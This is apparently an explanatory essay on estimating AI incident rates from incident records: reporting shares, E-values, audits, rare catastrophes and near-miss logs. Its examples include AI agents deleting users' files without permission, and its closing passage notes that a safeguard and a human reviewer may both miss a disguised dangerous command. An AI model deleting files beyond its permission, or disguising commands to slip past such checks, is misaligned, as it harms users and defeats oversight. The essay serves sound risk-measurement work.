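Even a real rise in incidents may only mean that more people use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents with an index of use and finds that use is growing substantially faster. The paper reports that this result held up in extensive sensitivity testing and fits the falling incident rates that AI providers disclose. However, the comparison has only three yearly data points, and several data series have no figures for 2023, the base year. The incident index also combines actual harms, attempted misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits.

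News outlets may cover individual AI failures less as they become routine, which would lower r. If r had halved, a halving of reported incidents per hour of use would mean no improvement in the true incident rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that the falling ratio also does not show the absolute level of risk.

Self-driving cars show how much the denominator matters even when it is known. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database hardly changed from month to month, while companies' mileage in California grew. Abraham and colleagues calculate that incidents per million miles fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.27). They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rare Occurrence" or "Rapid Expansion", once using the database and once using the collisions that companies must report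 to the state. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Comparisons between systems need the same caution. Suppose one agent has three times as many reported deletions per hour of use as another. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends the *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden third factor would have to be to explain away a ratio:

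E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1))

Suppose the record shows deletions at three times the rate for one agent as for another. The two agents could still be equally safe if, for example, the first agent's users were about 5.4 times as likely to be professional programmers, and programmers were about 5.4 times as likely to appear in the record with a deletion. If the agents' reporting shares differ directly, perhaps because one developer runs a public bug tracker and the other answers complaints privately, a threefold difference is enough. That is easily possible when the reporting share, r, is between 0.05 and 0.5 for each agent.

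### What a record can do without a known reporting share

A record can set a lower bound on the incident rate without any information about r, because r can't exceed 1. Five genuine reports in a year imply a rate of at least about 2 a year with 95% confidence. The bound rises to about 4 if r is at most 0.5, and to about 20 if a survey shows that r is at most 0.1. False reports weaken these bounds, but an editor can check five reports by hand.

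An incident record can also refute some claims about risk. One verified case disproves a developer's statement that its agent never deletes files without permission, and several can disprove a claimed rate. If the true rate were one such deletion a year, the chance of five or more reports in a year would be about 1 in 270 with full reporting and lower with partial reporting, so five verified reports would refute the claim whatever share of deletions is reported. No number of reports can refute the claim that deletions are very common but rarely reported.

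First incidents are informative too. Abraham and colleagues interpreted the database's entries on self-driving cars using what they knew about the industry. They excluded Tesla's cars, because a human supervises them, and identified three turning points in California: the first incident involving Waymo in February 2016, one involving Cruise in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. They argue from this that a panel of experts could use incident records to judge what stage a risk has reached, even where counts alone mislead. This wasn't a blind test, because they already knew the history, and they accept that the turning points mark changes in deployment rather than in the cars' safety.

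The formulas also indicate where an audit, which estimates r from a sample of known incidents, would be most valuable. In the earlier example, an audit found 10 of 50 known incidents in the record, which put r between 0.10 and 0.34. Applied to the experts' range of 1 to 100, it gives these results:

| Evidence | 90% range for incidents a year | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 1 to 100 | 100-fold |
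| Five reports in one year | 5 to 163 | 33-fold |
| Fifty reports in ten years | 8 to 123 | 16-fold |
| Five reports in one year and the audit | 7 to 87 | 12-fold |
| Fifty reports in ten years and the audit | 12 to 62 | 5-fold |

One audit narrows the risk estimate more than nine further years of reports would. Which helps more depends on the number of reports so far, k, because chance variation alone gives a 90% range of about e^(3.29/√k). The range is 4-fold for five reports and about 10-fold for two. With more than about two reports, a tenfold uncertainty about the reporting share r is the larger problem, and an audit should come first. With none or one, the main problem is a lack of incidents, which an audit can't supply. The approximation is crude for such small counts, but it is a sensible basis for first auditing the kinds of harm that already have several reports and an unknown reporting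 share.

A better estimate of the incident rate doesn't give a precise estimate of total harm. In the cyber models, fixing any one of the four factors left much of the uncertainty about yearly damage, and Murray and colleagues found that all four contributed similarly to that uncertainty.

### Rare catastrophes and frequent minor harms

File deletions are common but poorly reported. Almost everybody would hear of a catastrophe, such as a disease outbreak that somebody started with the help of AI, so r would be close to 1, at least once investigators had established the cause. That leaves little uncertainty about reporting, but the count is zero, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance variation.

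Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as an exception to the general lack of data for checking risk models, because the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose. If every attack is reported, ten years without one give an upper 95% limit of 0.3 a year by the rule of three, or about one attack every three years. If experts think the rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, a decade without an attack has about a 90% chance even at the top of their range, so observing one barely changes their estimate.

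The limit also assumes that the risk was constant over those ten years. If an AI model that could help an attacker has existed for only two years, only those two years provide evidence about its effect, and the limit is 1.5 a year.

Aviation has the same difficulty with its strictest target. American rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 aircraft years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from the record alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine probability estimates with fixed safety requirements that a system must meet in specified situations. They argue that AI needs both, but that developers will find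 it hard to give strong guarantees for systems whose inner workings they don't fully understand.

An incident record may also fail to show how large the harm can be. A few dozen cases would probably show how much the damage from deleted files varies. But where the largest events cause most of the expected harm, a record that contains none of them leaves out the most important part of the risk. The experts' ranges may leave it out too. Murray and colleagues explain that their estimates capture uncertainty about the average, so the estimates probably understate the total risk if extreme events are more common than a bell curve would suggest. They recommend modelling such events separately.

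Incident data can help estimate the rate of rare events if they cover the steps that lead to those events. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation. Measuring the first probability requires tests with known error rates or logs of *near misses*, failures that somebody caught before they took effect. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous command 1,000 times a year, a safeguard misses one attempt in 100, and a human reviewer misses one in 1,000 of those. The expected rate of completed commands is then 0.01 a year, even if nobody has seen one.

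A developer could estimate each of these numbers from a few months of logs, whereas it would take about three centuries of direct records to rule out a rate above 0.01 a year. But multiplying the numbers assumes that the safeguard and the reviewer fail independently. If both miss the same kind of disguised command, the true rate could be as high as one a year.
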